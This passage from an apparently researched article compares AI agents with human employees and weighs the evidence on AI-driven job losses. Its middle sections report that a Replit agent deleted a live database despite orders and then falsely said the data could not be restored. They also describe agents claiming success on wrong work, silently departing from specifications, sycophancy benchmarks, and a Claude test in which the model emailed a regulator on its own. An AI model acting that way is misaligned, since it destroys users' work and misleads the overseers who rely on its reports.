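Many of the complaints workers file with the EEOC allege harassment. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) gives 35,774 harassment charges for fiscal 2024, the most since the agency began publishing the figure in 2010. About 40% of all charges that year alleged harassment and 48% alleged retaliation, according to another law firm, NT Lakis; a single charge can allege both. Employers paid $202.2 million over harassment charges in fiscal 2023, Littler reported.

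The $660 million comes to about $5.40 a year for each of the country's 121 million full-time employees. Sick leave, at 50 cents an hour, costs about $1,000 a year for each full-time worker. The EEOC's total leaves out most private lawsuits, as well as lawyers' fees, insurance and the weeks managers spend on an investigation. But even if complaints cost 50 times the official recoveries, that would be about $270 per employee, or a quarter of 1% of what a full-time worker costs.

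Some firms have a much worse year than the average suggests. In one sexual harassment case that the EEOC won, a jury awarded a woman more than $2 million. The court had to cut this to $300,000, the most the main federal discrimination law allows for such damages, even against the largest employers. State laws can allow more, and a small company could struggle to survive either sum. But the expense in that case arose from how her colleagues and at least one manager treated her, so a firm can avoid such costs by stopping harassment as well as by employing fewer people.

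### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organization gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. A customer who changes shops and an employee who resigns both use exit. Voice includes anything from a quiet word with a manager to a strike.

Managers can learn from exit that something is wrong, but often not what. Hirschman's best-known example was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about good service moved to the lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. Because the state covered the railway's losses, the lost revenue did not worry its managers enough to make up for the missing complaints.

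When an employee resigns over a dangerous machine instead of reporting it, the firm loses a chance to repair it before the next person uses it. Hirschman thought loyalty made people more willing to speak up before they left, though speaking up works better if managers know that employees can leave. An AI agent doesn't resign over bad conditions and seldom objects to them, so in the ordinary course of work its employer gets neither signal.

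### Internal reports and lawsuits

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting professors, looked for evidence that companies benefit when employees speak up. They obtained records from internal reporting systems, the hotlines and web forms that staff can use to report harassment, theft, safety problems or false accounting. The first version of their study covered more than 900 American public companies. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* describes a later version covering nearly two million reports from 1,000 companies, all supplied by NAVEX, which sells such systems.

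The researchers measured how actively each firm used its internal whistleblowing system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with later lawsuits. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the results for an increase of one standard deviation in use. If use follows a bell curve across firms, that is the difference between an average firm and one with higher use than about five in six firms.

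| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years (material lawsuits) | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

The researchers found no sign that active internal reporting systems led to more reports to regulators. Their explanation is that every large firm has problems, and internal reports let managers deal with them before somebody sues.

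The study does not prove that reports prevent lawsuits, because it did not randomly assign companies to encourage them. Firms with active systems were also older and more profitable, and among large companies they tended to have better governance. A well-run firm may both listen to its staff and give them less reason to sue. However, another likely bias would make reports look harmful, since a firm with serious misconduct should have more reports and more lawsuits. The study still found that firms with more reports had fewer lawsuits.

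An article for NAVEX describes executives who aimed to receive no hotline reports, and points out that a firm can easily achieve this by not telling staff that the hotline exists. A workforce of AI agents would reach the same target without any improvement in how the firm behaves.

MiMedx, a company that makes tissue products for treating wounds, shows how ignoring employees' reports can hurt a company. In November 2016 employees told managers about "channel stuffing", which means shipping distributors more than they need to record the sales early. The company denied it and sued two of the employees. An internal investigation later found misconduct, MiMedx had to correct its accounts, and a jury convicted two of its former executives. If AI agents had processed those shipments, fewer people would have been in a position to notice.

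### Why many employees stay silent

Human workers complain much less than the joke implies. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) cites a survey in which at least 1 in 28 American workers said they had been sexually harassed at work in a year. Only about 1 in 11,000 files a formal charge, so there are roughly 390 victims for every charge, though some of the others complain to HR and some may have experienced conduct that falls short of the legal definition.

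Fear of punishment is part of the reason workers don't complain. The share of sexual harassment cases that involved retaliation rose from 52% in 2000 to 72% in 2015. Dahl and Knepper reasoned that if fear keeps victims quiet, they should be more cautious about filing charges when losing a job would hurt them more. Only those with the strongest evidence would then file, and the EEOC would find merit in a larger share of the charges.

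In 2013, North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and its maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. The share of sexual harassment charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to other states. If harassment did not become more severe at the same time, many victims with weaker but genuine cases had stopped coming forward.

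AI could have the same effect. An employee who believes an AI agent could replace her feels she has more to lose by annoying her manager, even if she is wrong. A firm that often talks about replacing staff may therefore receive fewer complaints from the people it keeps and wrongly conclude that they are happier.

### Agents that accept bad instructions

Besides complaining about conduct, employees tell managers when a plan won't work. Suppose a manager tells an assistant to email all customers about a price rise, forgetting that some have contracts that fix their price for two years. An assistant who knows the contracts would probably point this out. An AI agent might check the contracts, but it might simply send the emails and report that it had finished.

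Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user. In one common test, researchers ask a model a question, dispute its answer and record whether the answer changes. In SycEval, a 2025 study by researchers at Stanford, three leading models of the time changed their answers in 58% of cases. About three quarters of those changes were from wrong to right. The harmful changes, from right to wrong, occurred in about 15% of all cases. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of change "regressive sycophancy".

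Such percentages depend heavily on the design of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticizes SycEval for varying the timing and forcefulness of the objection together, which makes their effects hard to separate. BrokenMath, a 2025 benchmark, is closer to the problem of the bad instruction. It asks models to prove false statements adapted from competition problems. GPT-5, the best model tested, produced a "proof" 29% of the time instead of pointing out the mistake. Today's models are far better at mathematics and probably catch more of these errors.

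Developers can make the problem worse by trying to make models pleasant. A 2026 study in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Andreessen praised the bot for apologizing cheerfully and trying again, but a human designer who says that purple and green will be unreadable on screen may save the client a week.

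### Guessing and reporting success

A good employee also says when she doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Leading models differ widely on this measure.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 60%, so it answers 24 of the other 40 questions wrongly and declines 16, which makes 29% of its answers wrong. The second has a rate of 5%, so it gives two wrong answers and declines 38 questions, which makes about 3% of its answers wrong. A manager could rely on the second model much more, even though both give the same number of correct answers. The spread between models also suggests that guessing depends partly on training, which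 developers can change.

Agents can be just as unreliable when they report on their own work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which a coding agent handled business tasks in the kind of software companies use for stock, orders and accounts. The agent almost always reported success, even when the result was wrong. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in a fridge and wrote working code to apply it. The software would have rejected a misspelled field name, but it accepted this rule, which a warehouse worker would have objected to.

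Some AI agents depart from their instructions without mentioning it. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) documents cases in which an agent considered a design that met a requirement, then chose one that did not, for a reason it had made up. For example, an agent might decide that hiding a customer's records is as good as deleting them. Many programmers keep a file of standing instructions for their agents. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents followed such instructions more often than not, but never followed some of them. An employee who thinks a rule is pointless may break it too, but she is more likely to complain first, which alerts her manager to the problem.

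A complaint from a person can still help. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. The agents could complete most of the requests individually but finished only about half of the chains, because they built later work on mistakes they had not noticed. Reviewing agents could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work. Agents recovered part of the loss when an outside check flagged a problem, but a fresh start without that message did not help.

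### Outages and accidents

AI agents don't fall ill, but the services they run on sometimes fail. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT, Claude and many other services for several hours. If an AI service works 99.5% of the time, a firm loses 0.5% of its agents' hours, less than half the share that employees lose to illness. But in an office of 100 people, about one is off sick at any moment and the others can cover, whereas an outage stops every agent at once, along with any employees who can no longer work without them. A firm can reduce this risk by paying for a second provider.

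An agent can also do more damage in a few seconds than a drunk employee could. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding company that a16z has funded. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive apologized.

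Researchers have since tried to measure smaller accidents. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents altered unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. Some agents asked to remove an unneeded file deleted the wrong one because they had not checked which parts of the program used it. An ordinary test of whether the agent finished its task would have missed many of these faults. The highest rates come from particular agents and tasks, so they don't describe typical work.

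### Agents that do complain

AI models can complain about an employer, as Claude Opus 4 did in a test that Anthropic described when it released the model in May 2025. The model was working for an imaginary drug company and found what looked like falsified trial data. It had access to email and instructions to act boldly in line with its values, and it emailed the American drug regulator to report the company. Anthropic said that such behaviour required unusually free access to tools and unusual instructions.

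A larger study in late 2025, *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, tested models from several companies in staged scenarios involving many kinds of misconduct. Some model families reported the misconduct to outsiders much more often than others. Instructions to act morally raised the reporting rate substantially, while harder tasks and detailed procedures lowered it. Anthropic has also let some models end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, which is a limited form of exit.

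An employer may find these agents more alarming than a complaining employee. A model with access to only a few files can mistake an odd but lawful transaction for fraud, and may send the email without checking with anyone. Human employees also often report outside the company. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied lawsuits in which whistleblowers accused firms of defrauding the government and found that only half had reported the problem internally first. Whistleblowers were less likely to report internally where governance was weak.

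A better arrangement would let the agent report suspected problems within the firm. A payroll agent could hold a suspicious payment and send the evidence to an auditor instead of making the payment or writing to the police. The firm would then need to pay someone to read these reports, which would resemble HR complaints and include some false alarms.

### Whether people have become cheaper than agents

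Andreessen's firm, a16z, has published a less flattering account of AI agents as employees. According to InternetUA's *«Люди стали дешевшими за програмне забезпечення»* (2026), it ran an essay in July 2026 by George Sivulka, who heads Hebbia, an AI company in a16z's portfolio. Hebbia's *You just hired a million bad employees* says that, for the first time in history, "humans are cheaper than software". Parts of it read like a reply to the Rogan interview. Sivulka writes that AI doesn't quit, but it "dies" when a session ends or a new model comes out. He adds that people trust it, yet it can "fail confidently in perfect formatting".

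Sivulka blames management for most of the waste. Hiring takes time, so a bad process spreads slowly through a human workforce, whereas agents can copy a bad instruction until it has cost millions. He says perhaps one employee in 100 knows how to give an agent the right background. The others leave agents to correct themselves repeatedly, and every attempt costs money. Sivulka's company, Hebbia, helps businesses use AI, so he sells a remedy for the problem he describes, and the essay offers no data for its headline claim.

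a16z's post promoting the essay, which the account AI Will (2026) shared on X, did give some numbers. At the median firm an agent costs about $80 an hour, roughly the same as a software engineer. At the extremes it costs $4 or $7,000, depending on how people manage it. For comparison, the average full-time worker in the American private sector costs $54 an hour, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for June.

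Employers care about the cost of a finished job, and an hourly price is a poor guide to it because an agent may do far more or far less in an hour than a person. Suppose an engineer paid $80 an hour needs eight hours for a task, which costs $640. An agent attempts the same task in one hour, and the engineer spends half an hour briefing it and checking the result. The cost of each accepted job is the cost of an attempt, including the engineer's time, divided by the share of attempts that succeed.

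| Agent's hourly cost | Cost of one attempt, with checking | Cost per accepted job if half succeed | Success rate at which it matches the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $44 | $88 | 7% |
| $80 | $120 | $240 | 19% |
| $7,000 | $7,040 | $14,080 | None |

At the median price, the agent is much cheaper than an employee if it succeeds half the time, but more expensive if it succeeds one time in ten. Nearly all the expense of the $4 agent is the engineer's half-hour, so a cheaper model would save little. The table also assumes that the engineer catches every failure. If one accepted job in 50 contains a hidden error that costs $10,000 to fix, the average job costs another $200. Employees make expensive mistakes too, so a fair comparison would add the cost of their errors to the $640. Sivulka accepts part of this logic, since he adds that well-managed agents are cheaper than people when a firm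 uses them at scale.

### Correcting every copy, and falling prices

Supporters of agents reply, with good reason, that a developer can correct many of these faults in every copy at once. A company that wants 10,000 employees to stop making a mistake has to train each of them, and some will forget. After Lemkin lost his database, Replit began separating customers' test data from their live data automatically, which protected people who had never heard of the accident.

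Faults can spread just as quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and praise obviously bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings from users. The company's tests before the release had not stopped the update, and users' public complaints helped expose the problem.

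Sycophancy is also harder to remove than a faulty database setting. If a model never changed its answer, false objections would have no effect, but users also couldn't correct its mistakes, and in SycEval most of the changes were improvements. Developers have to train the model to distinguish good objections from bad ones, which takes much of the same knowledge as answering correctly.

The reply to concerns about cost is that the price of a given level of AI ability falls fast. The summary of an earlier podcast, *Marc Andreessen*, quotes him as saying that the price of AI is falling "much faster than Moore's law", the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 supports him, calculating that the cost of matching the test scores of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in late 2022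 to 7 cents two years later.

Firms rarely keep using an old model once its price falls. They move to a better one and give it longer jobs. *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* (Mboizi, 2026) reports an a16z analysis of OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Agents there accounted for about five times as many tokens as people using models directly. If the price of a token falls by 90% while a firm uses 20 times as many, its bill doubles. That may still be a bargain if the agents get 20 times as much useful work done, but not if most of the extra tokens go to repeated attempts at the same task.

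## Whether AI is taking jobs

American employers attributed more than 140,000 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Andreessen thinks AI is mostly an excuse for these cuts. He calls unemployment "a red herring" in the debate about AI and says technology firms are hiring heavily. The evidence supports him so far, since unemployment is low and researchers have found no widespread job losses. But fewer young people are working in the occupations where AI can do the most work, and economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

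### Overstaffing and the December date

Andreessen said on the venture capital podcast 20VC that every large company was overstaffed by at least 25%, most of them by 50% and many by 75% (Angelo, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*, 2026). He said these companies hired too many people after the pandemic began, and that AI has given them a "silver bullet excuse" to lay workers off.

If "overstaffed by 75%" means that a company has 175 employees for every 100 it needs, 43% of its staff are surplus. At a company overstaffed by 25%, the lowest figure, 20% are surplus. American firms with 500 or more employees employ over 60 million people, so even that share implies 12 million surplus workers, well above the roughly 7 million Americans who are now unemployed. If large companies used AI as an excuse to dismiss even half of the 12 million, unemployment would jump unless other employers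 hired them quickly, whether or not AI was the real cause. Andreessen may expect other employers to do so, but his view of overstaffing makes unemployment harder to dismiss as a red herring.

Technology companies did hire too many people. Angelo notes that Amazon doubled its headcount between 2019 and 2021, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, cut 12,000 jobs in 2023 after a hiring spree. Jack Dorsey, who cut 40% of the staff of the payments company Block in February 2026, admitted that overhiring was part of the reason. Andreessen offered no comparable evidence about large companies in other industries, such as supermarkets, hospitals and manufacturers. Alphabet's cuts also show that a company could dismiss surplus staff in 2023 without blaming AI.

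He also argued that until December 2025 AI "was not actually good enough" to do any of the jobs that companies were cutting, so "it just can't have been AI". Many programmers also noticed a large improvement in coding agents around then. But the argument covers only layoffs before that date. Block's cut came two months later, and Meta's and Intuit's came in May. Big companies plan layoffs months ahead, so they may have decided on some of the early 2026 cuts the previous autumn, but the argument can't rule out AI as a cause of layoffs made that summer or later.

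Companies can also cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In December 2025, Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives worldwide for *Harvard Business Review*. About 60% said their organizations had already reduced staff in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Andreessen could fairly say that AI wasn't doing the jobs cut in anticipation, but workers still lost them because of AI, or at least because of their managers' beliefs about it.

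### The reasons companies gave

The job cuts that coincided with the Rogan interview had mixed explanations. Meta told staff that cutting about 8,000 jobs would help it run more efficiently and offset its other investments, the largest of which are in AI data centres. Angelo had written in March that Meta was reportedly planning layoffs because AI made its workers more efficient. If Meta cut jobs to pay for computers, people lost their jobs because of AI, but AI didn't necessarily take over any of their work. Intuit said it was cutting 17% of its workforce to simplify the company.

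Other employers have tied their plans to AI more directly. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its manufacturing and shipping workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The insurer Allstate also plans to employ fewer people as part of an AI efficiency project.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. CFi.CN reports the firm's figures for AI, and *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals. The table compares the first 11 months of each year. The 2025 figures for AI and government are calculated from the percentage changes in the two reports.

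| Announced job cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All employers | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Attributed to AI | About 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share of all cuts | About 5% | 21% |
| Technology companies | 153,536 | 178,450 |
| Government | About 300,000 | 23,794 |

More than half of the 41% fall in all announced cuts comes from government, where the wave of federal cuts in 2025 has passed, so the fall supports Andreessen less than it appears to. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than the year before. The number of cuts that employers attribute to AI also varies widely from month to month. It was 20,992 in November, over 16 times as many as in October. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the companies citing AI now included insurers and makers of consumer products, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says*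 (2026).

Even the 2026 total is small, at about 13,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers typically lay off or discharge each month for all reasons. Even if AI caused every cut attributed to it, it would account for less than 1% of layoffs. The total is also far below a forecast Angelo cited in March of over 500,000 AI-related cuts in 2026.

### Why employers' reasons mislead

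Blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes is known as AI washing. A chief executive may prefer to cite AI because it sounds modern, whereas blaming overhiring admits a mistake and blaming weak sales alarms investors. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), an article in the trade publication Human Resources Director, reports advice from Challenger's firm and the labour data company Lightcast that a layoff plan citing AI must name the work that AI changes. Outsiders can use the same test. "AI efficiencies" could mean almost anything, but if an insurer says that software now reads its repair estimates, its own staff can check whether that is true.

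Employers may also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Bill Winters of Standard Chartered had to apologize for how he described replacing people. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if automation, including AI, contributed. According to Bloomberg, roughly 160 companies, including Amazon, had filed by early 2026 and none had ticked it, even though Amazon had talked publicly about AI reducing its office workforce. Some companies may have left AI's role off the form despite telling investors about it, while others may have exaggerated it to investors and filled in the form truthfully.

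Announcements also leave out the people a company never hires. Suppose a firm has 100 programmers and normally hires ten beginners each year to replace the ten who leave. If agents let it hire only five, it halves its openings without dismissing anybody, and nothing appears in Challenger's count. But that count also includes planned cuts that may never happen. Procter & Gamble has until 2030 to make its cuts, and could achieve some of them by not replacing people who retire.

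### Unemployment in November 2026

National unemployment figures don't depend on the reasons employers give for job cuts. American unemployment fell from 4.1% in October to 4.0% in November, which is low by historical standards. New weekly claims for unemployment benefits had just dropped to 181,000, the fewest since 1969, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026). If companies were replacing staff with AI on a large scale, claims should have risen.

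Employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November than in October, while forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey (2026) explained in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the unemployment rate still fell because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. The official rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 41 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed and one of them stops looking, 40 out of 999 are unemployed, and the rate falls from 4.1% to 4.0% without anyone finding a job.

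Economists read the same report differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it, leaving employers few people to hire. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research said that job growth had averaged 47,000 over three months. He told Xinhua for *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that this was probably enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero. Unemployment can therefore stay low when companies create few jobs, as long as the country has few new workers. A low rate is good evidence against mass layoffs, but poor evidence that AI hasn't affected hiring.

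### The Stanford payroll study

The most discussed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American companies. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of their tasks that current AI could do or speed up. Bookkeepers and software developers have high exposure, and home health aides have very little.

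The study found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in its sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 1,000 young people in exposed jobs in 2022, there were about 890 in 2026, whereas there would have been about 1,100 if those jobs had grown like the others. The study's headline figure of 19% is this shortfall of 210 as a share of 1,100. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

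George's essay for a16z cites an earlier version of the study, which reported a 16% relative decline. That figure used data to September 2025 and came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen now prefer the simpler comparison, which gives a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The 16% is not directly comparable with these figures because the method differs. A summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), reports that estimates adjusted for firms, like the one a16z cites, still point in the same direction but now depend more on how the model is set up.

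The gap opened without a surge in layoffs, mainly because firms hired fewer young people. If firms had been dismissing young workers to make way for AI, the rate at which those workers left exposed jobs should have risen. Instead it fell after 2022, at least as much as in less exposed jobs.

The study's best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over whole tasks (automation) or work through them with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations with a lot of automation. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation went with employment growth about 8 to 10 percentage points lower, and the relationship weakened steadily with age. For workers over 40, employment grew somewhat faster in occupations where people mostly worked with the model. That fits Andreessen's idea that AI makes people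 more productive, though mainly for experienced workers.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have argued that higher interest rates could explain much of the gap. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing makes firms hire less. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates reduce employment generally but don't explain why beginners lost so much more. In the August version, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates only changed the decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and works best for industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates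 affected office jobs. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is better evidence against this explanation.

Andreessen's preferred explanation, over-hiring during the pandemic, also has some support. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations boomed in 2020 relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30 percentage points from its peak to June 2026. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the remaining 17 took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 levels. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the result, and leaving out technology firms shrank it only a little. Over-hiring at technology companies can therefore explain part of the fall but probably not most of it.

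Education is harder to rule out. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cut the decline from 18 percentage points to 9. In another version of the sample, it cut the decline from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 could be due to chance. This adjustment might also remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are best at the written knowledge that universities teach.

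Remote work may also have reduced junior hiring, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Using online profiles and job adverts, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link to AI.

ADP's customers also differ from American employers in general. They are larger, and more of their staff have exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Among young workers, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but 2.2 in the survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The researchers wrote that the difference is concentrated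 in education, health care and public administration, and that recent changes to the survey's population weights account for part of it.

Independent work gives the study some support. Tucker, who used government administrative records for the Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers but some evidence that fewer young people were starting exposed jobs. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022.

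That date counts against AI as the cause of the whole gap, because ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and few firms could have reorganized their hiring around it for some time. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the authors work, says that with the fullest set of adjustments the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes.

According to the lab's monthly dashboard, in the year before its October 2026 update, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, but also by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. Employment of men that age fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. Something other than AI is evidently reducing young women's employment, because it fell even in jobs that AI can hardly do.

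AI probably accounts for some of the gap, and a larger part of it since 2024, but nobody can yet give a reliable percentage. Most of the gap had opened before December 2025, when Andreessen says AI still couldn't do the jobs that companies were cutting. If he is right, AI replacing whole jobs can't explain most of the gap, unless firms hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve. But AI can also reduce hiring by doing part of a job. If it saves each of ten experienced employees a tenth of their time, the firm may not need an eleventh person.

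### Studies that find little overall change

Research on the whole workforce mostly supports Andreessen's view. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks changes in the mix of occupations by calculating the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore an earlier mix. For example, if clerks fell from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the change would be 2%. In October 2025, the lab found that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than over the same length of time in the early years of the internet. It also found that the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. In its early 2026 updates, the lab again found little disruption.

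Several groups have asked employers how AI is affecting jobs. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and their co-authors surveyed about 750 American executives and found little sign of a near-term decline in overall employment. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, but modest hiring at smaller ones would offset much of that.

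AI can take over some of a worker's tasks without eliminating the job. In an earlier Census Bureau survey, about 27% of the firms using AI in early 2024 said it had replaced some tasks that workers used to do, but only about 5% reported any change in their number of employees. An accountant who no longer types in invoices by hand can spend the time on other work, though the firm may later decide it needs fewer accountants.

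Executives may not know how AI has affected hiring several levels below them, and all of these surveys predate the strongest current models. The surveys are still a strong reason to doubt that AI had already caused mass job losses by early 2026.

A small change in total employment can also hide a large change for beginners. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the workers in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's sample in November 2022, and roughly 57% of them had jobs in the two groups most exposed to AI, so young workers in those groups were about 4.2% of all workers. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 they held in 2022 reduces total employment by about 0.9% over three and a half years, which is easy to overlook in national statistics that also reflect immigration, retirement and interest rates. The unemployment rate may not show it either, because a graduate who can't find a programming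 job might work in a café or return to university, and then counts as employed or outside the labour force.

### Jobs for software developers

Andreessen talks about software developers more than any other group. Crane and Soto found that their total number has kept growing slowly. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October update shows that since November 2022, employment has fallen a lot for developers aged 22 to 25 and modestly for the next-youngest groups, while it has grown for older developers. The pattern is similar for customer service staff.

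Job adverts support a weaker version of Andreessen's claim that technology firms are hiring heavily. On the job site Indeed, adverts for software developers reached more than twice their pre-pandemic level in early 2022, but had fallen to about a third below it by mid-2025. In February 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that these adverts were up 11% on a year earlier. A rise of that size would still leave them about a quarter below their pre-pandemic level. Adverts are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because firms can advertise posts they never fill.

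Blumenfeld reported that hiring plans among employers of all kinds were up 36% for 2026. She also found that technology companies had announced more job cuts than any other industry. Both can be true because a company may dismiss recruiters and junior programmers while hiring people to build AI products. The dismissed workers may not have the skills for the new jobs.

### Figures that would count against each side

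Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that economists at Goldman Sachs expect layoffs and hiring to stay low through 2027, before AI displaces more people in later years. Korinek's model also allows several good years before wages collapse, so one more year of low unemployment would not settle the argument. The figures in the table would be better evidence, particularly if several moved together.

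| Figure | Latest position | Against Andreessen | Against those who say AI is taking jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 4.0%, with a shrinking labour force | It rises, mainly among people from exposed jobs | It stays low after the labour force starts growing again |
| Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 | 19% in June 2026 | It widens and appears clearly in national surveys | It narrows while firms use more AI |
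| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | No comparable gap | They fall behind too | They keep pace as agents improve |
| Departures from exposed jobs | Lower than in 2022 | Dismissals rise faster there than elsewhere | They stay low |
| Developers' jobs | Growing slowly overall, falling for the young | The total falls although software gets cheaper | Jobs for beginners recover |

Comparing exposed occupations with others matters because an ordinary recession would raise unemployment almost everywhere. The earliest warning may appear in the row for experienced workers. The payroll data already contain weak signs that the gap has begun to reach people in their late twenties and early thirties. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 grew about 5 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth, though the difference could be due to chance.

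The row for developers' jobs covers the most direct test of Andreessen's economic theory, because he expects demand for cheaper software to create work. If agents keep improving and firms still hire more developers, including beginners, his critics would have to explain why the occupation most exposed to AI is growing.

### What the public fears

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of adults said it would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. That August, 71% told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In March 2026, 70% told Quinnipiac University that AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

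Andreessen replies that voters care more about other things, and cites a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. The results don't conflict, because a person can believe that AI will destroy jobs and still choose a candidate based on food prices. The ranking may also understate the fear of losing work to AI, since someone with that fear could pick "jobs" or "the cost of living" instead of "AI".

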